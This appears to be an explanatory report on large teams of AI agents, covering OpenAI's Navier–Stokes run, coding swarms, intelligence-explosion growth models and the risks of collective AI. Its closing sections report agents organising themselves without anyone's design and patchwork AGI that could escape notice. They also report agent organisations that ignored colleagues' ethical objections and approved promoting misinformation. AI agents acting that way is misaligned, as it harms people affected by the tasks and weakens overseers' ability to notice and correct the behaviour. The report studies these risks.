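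The last step toward integration is to train the components together from the start. Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts, networks in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts". For each token, a small part of the network called a router selects a few experts and combines their outputs. Kimi K2.5 uses 8 of 384 experts for each token, so it uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts. The name is misleading because nobody assigns the experts subjects, and an expert can't answer a question alone. The router and the experts learn together, which solves the compatibility problem but requires very fast communication. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips.

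### More components or more from each

Mixtures of experts show that hundreds of parts can be useful when trained together. For components that can also work alone, closer integration has so far mainly increased each one's contribution. The Conductor learned to use about three steps, and Cache-to-Cache's main results involve two models. Kimi's swarms are far larger but are most useful for jobs that consist of hundreds of separate tasks.

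Training also does little about the orchestrator's limited context window. If 300 workers reported at once, each would have room for fewer than 900 tokens in Kimi K2.6's window and more than 3,000 in K3's. The extra room comes from a better single model rather than better coordination.

A search for new materials gives some evidence on how the best number of agents changes when they share what they find. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), AI agents looked for conditions that would make an exotic state of matter more robust. Swarms whose agents could build on each other's findings outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions and tools. Each campaign had only two isolated agents, so some of the swarms' advantage may come from having more agents. On one problem, the best results of swarms with 5, 18 and 48 agents were 7.06, 10.56 and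 10.76, on a scale where 1 means no strong result.

Larger swarms used fewer calculations per agent. Multiplying the median per agent by the number of agents gives roughly 1,200 calculations for the swarm of 5, about the same for the swarm of 18, and 2,500 for the swarm of 48. The swarm of 18 therefore got a much better result than the swarm of 5 with about the same number of calculations, while the swarm of 48 used twice as many for a further improvement of 2 per cent. On a second problem the results were 16.29, 15.62 and 16.05, with no benefit from size. Luck may explain some of these differences, since another swarm of 18 on the first problem, listed separately, reached only 4.39. Still, even with shared findings, the 30 agents beyond the first 18 added little on either problem.

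## What large deployed teams of agents have done

The largest swarms in those experiments had a few hundred agents. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 at once to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and other companies have used teams of agents to research questions, write a compiler and build a web browser. These projects weren't controlled experiments, so it is often hard to tell how much of their success came from having a team.

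### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company organised the agents.

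OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents ran on a new internal model that was significantly more capable than the publicly available GPT-6 Astra. Each agent could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages with the other agents in its group.

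The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that flows always stay smooth, while C and D state that they can break down. OpenAI had some groups of agents look for a proof of smoothness and others look for a counterexample. This is an easy way to divide a problem because no group needs another's results.

Other agents worked on problems that OpenAI considered easier. One was whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), can develop a singularity when no outside force acts on the fluid. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can, which surprised OpenAI. It then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

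OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, then used those ideas to write new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

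So the agents messaged each other freely within a group, while OpenAI's staff and Codex acted as an orchestrator between groups.

### How loosely the group was tied

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens (about 36,000 words). The chips that jointly run a model like Llama 3 70B communicate far more often, exchanging results 160 times for every token.

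If 10,000 agents ran for all 88 hours, each sent about three messages an hour. The true rate was probably higher, because Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI deployed the 10,000 agents after the Euler result, which would leave them at most 38 hours. If they sent all the messages in that time, each sent at least seven an hour. The figure of 48,000 tokens per message doesn't depend on how long the agents ran.

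OpenAI has not said how long the messages were or how many agents read each one. If they averaged 500 tokens, they would have made up only 1 per cent of what the agents wrote, but would still have totalled some 15 million tokens an hour, enough to fill a 200,000-token context window more than 70 times. No agent could have read them all. If each message went to ten agents, each agent would have had about 15,000 tokens an hour to read, which is easily manageable. Sending all the messages would have used about one seven-thousandth of the capacity of a gigabit internet connection.

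The group was therefore very loosely integrated, and its members spent nearly all their effort on their own reasoning. This suggests that a group can do mathematics at the highest level without its members sharing internal states, at least if each member is already very capable.

However, an average is a poor measure of how much the messages mattered. A single message with the right intermediate result could save thousands of agents from looking for it. The Euler solution, which OpenAI put into a prompt, may have been more useful than most of the 2.7 million messages.

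### Whether it took 10,000 agents

OpenAI used groups of different sizes but has not said how large the other Navier–Stokes groups were or how far they got, and it reported no attempt with a single agent. Giving one agent the same amount of compute would have been impractical, because at the same speed it would have needed about a century to write 130 billion tokens. But OpenAI could have compared the group with 10,000 agents that were unable to communicate. With Lean to check their proofs, one of those agents might have found the solution alone. In that case, the advantage of using many agents would have come from repeated attempts rather than collaboration.

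The Euler result gives some reason to doubt that Navier–Stokes required so many agents. The Euler run used a hundred agents for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, while the Navier–Stokes run used up to 880,000. The comparison is very rough because the problems differ, and the Navier–Stokes agents started with the Euler solution and switched to a further trained version of the model during the run. OpenAI devoted its resources to Navier–Stokes because that problem now looked the most promising, and it did not report that a hundred agents had tried it and failed.

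The difference in cost is also large. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, Quanta Magazine reports. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. The Euler proof would have cost less than $100,000 if its agents wrote at about the same speed.

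People also contributed a good deal. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when to combine the groups' ideas. The rumour gave them reason to think that a Millennium problem was within reach. The agents also did not have to invent the whole strategy, because the proof relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine, they had found a way to build a singularity out of an infinite sequence of layers, each harmless on its own. Their method required an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth.

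The biggest limitation of this evidence is that OpenAI ran thousands of copies of a model stronger than any the public could use. A better test of whether weaker models can replace a stronger one would be to see if 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra could have found the same proof.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained related results by directing AI models themselves. In August 2026, after almost a year of work, they proved that the Euler equations can form a singularity under a smooth outside force. In November they released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can form a singularity without an outside force, whereas OpenAI's proof requires one.

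Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily. He explains that their Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes experts had expected to work, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. He says the proof still needs a proper write-up. The Lean version takes the approximate solution as given, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported a day after the release that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet published that solution. Tao doesn't say how many agents they used, and they do not appear to have published a number. Two people directing AI models can evidently reach results of this kind without OpenAI's organisation. However, they may also have used many agents, and by November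 they could read OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from drafts he had put into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the drafts, but that it can't rule out that de-identified usage data helped improve its models.

### A lead agent with weaker helpers

In the research tool Anthropic introduced in 2025, a lead agent plans a search, starts several helpers at once, and combines what they find. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the task among its helpers, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and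 failed.

In this test, a team of mostly weaker models beat a stronger one, but it probably used far more computation. Anthropic estimates that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. A team can use more tokens than a single agent partly because each helper has its own context window.

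Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

Early versions of the system wasted much of their effort. When the lead agent told its helpers to "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 and two others did the same work on current supply chains. More detailed instructions reduced this problem. Anthropic still thought that teams were a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other, and that most programming has fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does.

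### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Eight months later, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, gave a team of agents a large programming task anyway. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks without internet access to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a processor. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

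The project cost just under $20,000 and took nearly 2,000 sessions. The average session cost $10, with an agent reading about a million tokens and writing 70,000. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents had to keep notes on their progress for later sessions.

The agents had no orchestrator and did not message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a small file with the task's name to the shared project. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, Git, the software that tracks everyone's changes, forced it to choose another. When an agent finished its task, it merged its code with the others' and deleted the task file.

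Running the agents in parallel worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so the extra 15 didn't help.

Carlini solved this problem with GCC, an established compiler. A test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, like the two time limits in the billing program. Finding these pairs required testing combinations of files.

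The agents could therefore work in parallel on Linux only after a person had found a way to divide the task. The method also required a finished compiler to compare with, which a team building something new would not have.

Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining faults, but new features and fixes often broke parts that already worked. The agents failed to write a suitable component for the first stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project. A single model upgrade overcame that limit, but Carlini did not report whether a larger team of the older model could have done the same.

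### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a similar system of claims, but it failed. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. They all had to update one shared file that listed who was doing what, and only one agent could use it at a time, so the others had to wait. Some agents held the file too long or failed to release it. Carlini's agents avoided this wait because each locked only its own task.

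Even without the locks, no agent took on the hard parts of the project, because the agents all had equal status and tended to make small, safe changes.

Cursor then separated planning from other work. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, describes a tree in which a root planner divides the project and can give parts of it to other planners, which can divide them again. Each worker carries out one task, has no contact with other workers, and sends a single report to the planner that requested the work.

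An earlier version also had an integrator that checked and merged everything, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it. Lin also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Allowing some errors let the work continue, and the number of errors stayed small and roughly constant.

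In January 2026, Cursor's agents used this approach to write more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak. Lin later wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that in July Cursor tested an improved method against the old one. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no access to the original code or the internet and did not know which tests Lin would use to grade them. Under the new method, planners had to make sure no two branches of the tree decided the same question. Agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts between changes.

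Both methods used the same models and had four hours. The old method passed between 11 and 77 per cent of the tests, depending on the models, and the new one passed between 73 and 85 per cent. The difference was largest with Grok 4.5.

| Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between agents' changes | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
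| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, including three for the same job | 9 |
| Tests passed after four hours | None recorded, as Lin had paused the run | 80 per cent |

The old team submitted changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but much of that activity was agents interfering with each other's work. Since both teams used the same models, the experiment is good evidence that the meta-algorithm alone can determine whether a large team works.

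Lin also varied the models. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the project cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Opus 4.8 as the planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as the workers, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both teams eventually passed all the tests. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large project, such as dividing the work and making the main design decisions, require the best models.

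This is the most direct evidence from a real project that weaker, cheaper models can replace stronger ones for most of a team's work. But the manual described in detail what the program should do, and the models had very likely seen SQLite's public source code in training, so the workers had little to discover for themselves. Lin also tried teams made up entirely of Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, but graded their work only informally. He did not compare any team with a single agent, so the results don't show that a team was better than one strong agent.

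People decided how to organise all these teams. But in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves into a hierarchy, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

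## Economic models of AI research by very many agents

The agents in those projects did mathematics or wrote software, but agents can also do AI research. A large collective of weaker models might then build the stronger single model instead of matching it. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, whereas a human researcher takes decades to raise and train. Economists have an equation for how the number of researchers affects the pace of progress, which forecasters now apply to AI.

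### The growth equation

In the standard version, technology improves at the rate

*g* = *c* × *S*^λ / *A*^β.

*A* is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, *S* is the amount of research under way, and *c* is a constant. Dividing by *A*^β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

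The exponent λ reflects the losses from working in parallel, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0, the extra researchers add nothing. With a million times more researchers, progress starts out 1,000 times as fast at λ = 0.5 but only about 63 times as fast at λ = 0.3. If ideas didn't get harder to find along the way, ten years of progress would take less than four days at λ = 0.5 and about two months at λ = 0.3.

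Whether progress then speeds up or slows down also depends on β. In the simplest model of AI improving itself, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the research effort by 2^λ and the difficulty by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion.

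History gives some evidence about the ratio of λ to β. If progress has been steady, growth in research effort has just offset the growing difficulty. In that case, software doubling three times while research inputs doubled twice implies that λ/β is 1.5. But λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4 fits this history as well as λ = 0.3 with β = 0.2. A millionfold increase in researchers would speed up progress about 4,000 times in the first case and 63 times in the second. Estimating λ itself requires varying the number of researchers working on the same problem at the same time, which is much easier with AI agents than with people.

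Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that ten times as many AI agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens from a single agent, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. In one comparison, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each used half as many as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in half the time.

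If Ord's range held for a million agents, they would be worth about 700 to 16,000 times as much as one agent. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. But the range comes from groups far smaller than a million, and using the equation here means assuming that the same exponent applies at any size.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this assumption is implausible. The paper gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers wouldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The growth equation has no such limit, since for any λ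 above 0, a large enough *S* makes progress arbitrarily fast.

He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. It limits how many researchers can be useful at once, and any beyond that number add nothing. In the growth equation, *S* becomes the number of researchers available or the number that the current technology can use, whichever is smaller.

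Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 researchers and a project grows from one researcher to a million. Progress speeds up 100 times instead of 1,000 at λ = 0.5, and 16 times instead of 63 at λ = 0.3. Growing to a billion researchers would give the same speedup. The ceiling would matter even more to a laboratory that already had 1,000 researchers of the same ability, because it could add only 9,000 useful ones. Its progress would speed up about threefold at λ = 0.5 and twofold at λ = 0.3.

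The ceiling can rise, and an intelligence explosion depends on how fast it does so. Suppose that every doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but that the next doubling also takes 1.5 times as much useful work. To keep the arithmetic simple, let λ be 1, let the first doubling take a year, and let the ceiling bind from the start unless it keeps up with the number of researchers. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

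| How much the ceiling rises with each doubling of efficiency | What happens | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 times, as fast as the number of researchers | Explosion, as in the standard model | Under 4 years |
| 1.7 times, slower than the number of researchers but faster than the difficulty | Slower explosion | About 6 years |
| 1.5 times, just enough to offset the difficulty | Steady growth without acceleration | 10 years |

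In Trammell's model, historical data can still rule out an explosion if AI software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If it has improved faster, the outcome also depends on the ceiling. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the ceiling has, so historical data are little help in estimating where the ceiling is.

He gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. The first is that many experiments consist of computations that must run one after another. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

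*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this kind of waiting. Each task is a network of steps, and a step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. When an agent runs out of ready steps of its own, a coordinator sends a new agent to any step that is ready. If a task has 1,000 steps of equal length and its longest chain has 50, any group needs at least the time of 50 steps to finish, so it can keep at most 20 agents busy on average. Chai rates a simulated run either by the share of steps completed or by the best result found. The best result is usually more relevant for research, because one excellent training method is worth more than a complete list of mediocre ones.

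Trammell's other reason is that researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out over the promising directions. Better coordination can raise this part of the ceiling without any change in the models. In Lin's SQLite project, for instance, the same models worked together far better when they were organised in a new way.

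### Work that still needs people

There is also a ceiling if AI can do only some of the tasks in research. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. If people have to do a fraction 1 − α of the tasks, research capacity with unlimited computation is

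*L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where *L* is the amount of human labour. The number σ, between 0 and 1 here, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With σ close to 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. AI that does 90 per cent of the tasks then multiplies research capacity by at most 10. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 100 times.

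More copies of a model add computation, but only a more capable model can take over more of the tasks. With σ = 0.5, a model that can do 90 per cent of the tasks never quite reaches 100 times the human researchers' capacity, however many copies are run. A model that can do 99 per cent of the tasks reaches 100 times that capacity with AI labour equal to 99 times the human labour, and its limit is 10,000 times.

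### An experiment to find the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period. His example is improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat work or interfere with each other. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far money and effort can raise that limit.

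The experiment would have to separate losses from parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. A hundred agents will probably find the easy improvements on the first day, so their progress may slow even if they cooperate perfectly. One way to separate the two would be to let a single agent work for much longer and see how quickly its progress slows. Trammell's technical paper also suggests studying which past improvements to NanoGPT researchers could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

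Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, ran a similar experiment on a small scale. One task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents sharing a folder got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 and the best known human solution took 2,461. This is open-ended machine-learning research with a clear score, as Trammell wants, but four agents are too few to reveal a limit to what adding agents can achieve.

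### The case that more agents mostly buy speed

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that adding more agents can produce the progress that models of an intelligence explosion require. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments on teams of agents that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but does much less to help teams solve harder ones. The improvement in how hard a problem teams can solve often shrinks very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. Naam finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents get much better at dividing those problems into parts.

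His charts compare the measured gains with those assumed in explosion models, first for up to 100 agents and then for up to a billion. The second chart defines one unit as each curve's gain from one to ten agents. On that scale, the gain from a billion agents is about 14,600 units under the growth equation with λ = 0.5, but only nine if every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. The shape of the curve therefore matters far more than the size of the gain from the first ten agents, and the measured part of the curve is tiny compared with the part that forecasters need.

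However, test scores can flatten in this way even when λ is fairly high. Suppose a single agent gains ten points whenever it uses ten times as many tokens. With λ = 0.5, a team gains five points when it grows tenfold. Both curves look flat next to the growth equation, but the larger team still does as much work as a single agent with about three times the tokens. To compare experiments with growth models, researchers have to convert scores into the amount of work a single agent would need to get the same result, as Ord did.

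Naam's other evidence comes from *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay published three weeks earlier on whether AI research can accelerate itself. He reports that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If these figures measured λ, it would be about 0.1, and a millionfold increase in AI labour would speed up research only fourfold. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them, and the extra tokens may have made the experiments better rather than more numerous, so the figures are better evidence of a bottleneck somewhere in the laboratory than of how well agents work together.

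Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback from better AI software to faster research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He wishes there were more experimental data and expects to revise his conclusions as evidence comes in. He describes newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment that could change his mind.

### Replies to Naam

The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, questions how much the argument matters while models keep improving steadily. The Kimi models support his doubt, since a single agent running each new version soon beat a swarm running the previous one. But Naam's argument is about how much copies of a given model can add. If better models come mainly from more chips and more training, progress can continue at its current pace without the self-reinforcing loop that explosion models predict.

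Results from human organisations may also understate how well AI teams will perform, because new copies of a model need no training to join a team. Trammell thinks this could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. He also warns that copies share their biases, so "a hundred Einsteins" might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But he thinks training could eventually make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human one.

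Another objection is that existing experiments test the wrong kind of team. In most of the systems that Epoch AI examined in 2025, agents had little need to coordinate, because they either attempted the same task or did separate parts of it without changing anything the others were using. Agents trained to work together may do better. Mollick (2026), who teaches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to have to design groups of agents as carefully as they would a company. He now thinks he was wrong, and that organising work is one more thing AI can learn. His view is an informed impression rather than a measurement, and Moonshot's trained swarms showed no measurable gain over a single agent when their maximum size tripled.

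Park and colleagues provide the most direct counterexample to Naam. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires solving unfamiliar problems, a team of agents that shared a folder did as well as four times as many independent agents, and this advantage grew with the size of the team. The teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve, so communication added ability as well as speed. But the best team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved only about 8 per cent of the tasks. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computation is scarce or there is no clear measure of progress. AI research has such a measure when the goal is faster training, but often lacks one when researchers must choose which new idea to spend a year on.

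### Measurements and guesses

The quantities in these models rest on very unequal evidence.

| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| λ for AI agents | Ord's range of about 0.5 to 0.7, measured on groups far smaller than a million |
| λ/β, which decides whether the standard model explodes | Estimates from past growth in software and research inputs, which can't reveal a ceiling |
| The number of agents that can be useful at once | A guess; the figure of 10,000 above is only an illustration |
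| How fast that number rises | A guess, although Lin's comparison shows that better organisation can help a great deal |
| The share of research tasks AI can do, and how far other work can replace the rest | Partly measurable with benchmarks; the values above are illustrations |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run fills none of these gaps, because the company reported no comparison with a smaller group working on the same problem. Trammell calls the value of his new parameter an important question that researchers have barely studied. That value could easily matter more than a precise value of λ. Without a ceiling, λ between 0.5 and 0.7 makes a million researchers 1,000 to 16,000 times as fast as one. With a ceiling of 10,000, they are 100 to 630 times as fast, and with a ceiling of 100, 10 to 25 times.

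## What it means for catastrophic risk and for rules on AI

If very large groups of agents can work together usefully, a dangerous ability could appear in a group before it appears in any single model. Most safety tests and laws on advanced AI apply to one model at a time, so they could miss it. How serious this gap is depends on how likely such a group is to form, whether anyone would notice it forming, and whether it would behave as well as its members do.

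### General intelligence as a patchwork

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills, none of them general on its own. The paper counts a system as AGI if it can do every task that people routinely do. Its argument starts from the uneven abilities of models. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools, their training data and the procedures that programmers have written for them. If an agent can find another with the skill it lacks, the network can do tasks that no member can do alone.

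In one example, four agents produce a report on a company's finances. The first divides up the work, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the revenue figures, and the fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first then writes the summary. These agents differ mainly in their tools, and one agent with all the tools could attempt the whole report. The example shows how agents might trade skills, but it is weak evidence that the result would be general intelligence.

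The economic argument is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to a suitable one. Common standards for connecting agents, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make trade between them easier. If connecting agents becomes almost free, the network of agents could grow faster than its safeguards.

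The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. In Cursor's SQLite project, using cheap worker models under a strong planner greatly reduced the cost. But on long research tasks, a stronger model was better value than a weaker one. Single models have also become more general since 2025, so fewer tasks need a specialist model.

A patchwork could develop gradually or suddenly, for instance if somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator, and its agents could hire people for jobs they can't do themselves. People might not notice it developing, because nobody would have to intend it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. This adds breadth to the strictest yardstick from the first section. So far, collectives have met that yardstick only on narrow tasks,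 such as a million-move puzzle.

### How better coordination could tip a population

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how a population of agents might suddenly organise itself. Agents meet in pairs, and each either goes ahead or defers. If only one goes ahead, it earns 6 and the other earns 2. If both defer, they earn 3 each, and if both go ahead, they lose 1 each. If agents can't tell whose turn it is and each looks only to its own earnings, they end up choosing at random, which earns them 2.5 on average. They would earn more if both always deferred, but then either could gain by going ahead. Agents that always take opposite roles average 4. Two coding agents face a similar choice when one should write a file and the other review it, since both lose work if they edit it at once.

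Each agent carries a record of its recent actions, which fades with time. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of how their records compare, and the one that seems to have gone ahead more often goes ahead again, which strengthens its record. If records fade faster than this feedback builds them up, the agents stay alike. If not, small accidental differences grow until the population splits into leaders and followers.

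For one kind of task at a standard strength, the split happens when this quantity exceeds 1:

2*βη*(1 − *ρ*)/(*γσ*).

Here *β* is how strongly actions change an agent's record, *γ* is how fast the record fades, *σ* is the noise in the reading, and *η* is the agent's skill at interpreting the reading, which is about 0.4 for a single reading. The correlation between partners' records, *ρ*, is 0 for random pairs and approaches −1 if a matching system pairs agents with opposite records.

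If *β* equals *γ*, *σ* is 1 and pairs are random, the quantity is 0.8 and roles fade away. If the platform makes the records easier to read, so that *σ* falls to 0.7, the quantity rises to 1.14 and stable roles appear. Matching agents with opposite records would raise it to nearly 1.6. The agents are the same in all three cases, so testing one agent at a time would miss the change.

Coordination can't make up for very weak agents. At the original noise level, even the best matching fails if *η* is below 0.25. Puelma Touzel calls this a cognitive floor, but the platform can also lower it by making records clearer or longer-lasting.

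With many kinds of task, roles may appear in one kind after another or in all of them at once, depending on how strongly each kind encourages roles. An operator could detect this in advance, because the records spread out before the split. In the simplest case, their variance is twice its baseline when the quantity is 0.5 and ten times when it is 0.9. But outsiders would need the platform's data to measure this, and the operator has little reason to share that data. In one simulated set of tasks, making the sequence easier to predict removed about 40 per cent of the efficiency gained from coordination.

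These results come from theory and simulation, with no experiments on language models. Puelma Touzel assumes that the kinds of task never change and that a very large population of agents report their records honestly, choose the action most likely to be rewarded, and meet many partners. Puelma Touzel warns that language models depart from this ideal behaviour in ways that are hard to describe. Even in the model, organisation raises the reward per meeting from 2.5 to at most 4, which is a useful division of labour but far from general intelligence.

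Experiments provide good support for the more modest claim that coordination can change what a group does while its members stay the same. Cursor's new method for organising agents outperformed the old one with the same models, and changing one line of a prompt made the flag-guessing groups much more accurate. Agents can also take on roles that no one designed, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

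### Groups that behave worse than their members

A group of AI agents may behave in unexpected ways even if its abilities are predictable. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running the same model on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on real US enforcement cases. In one of these, the agents had to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discrimination. The other two were programming jobs. In one, the agents had to recommend news from a collection in which fake stories attracted more readers. In the other, they had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

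With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better at business and worse at ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters who didn't know which system had written a consulting proposal gave the single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and the organisations 0.38. Single agents refused more of the jobs, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the difference in the automated ethics scores.

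Splitting up the work seems to have caused much of the problem. A single agent handling the whole job always considered the ethics, but an agent whose only task was to project revenue usually did not. When some agents objected to a plan, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one programming run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation. The billing fault from the first section could be overlooked in the same way, because an objection, like a time limit, has no effect unless it reaches whoever decides.

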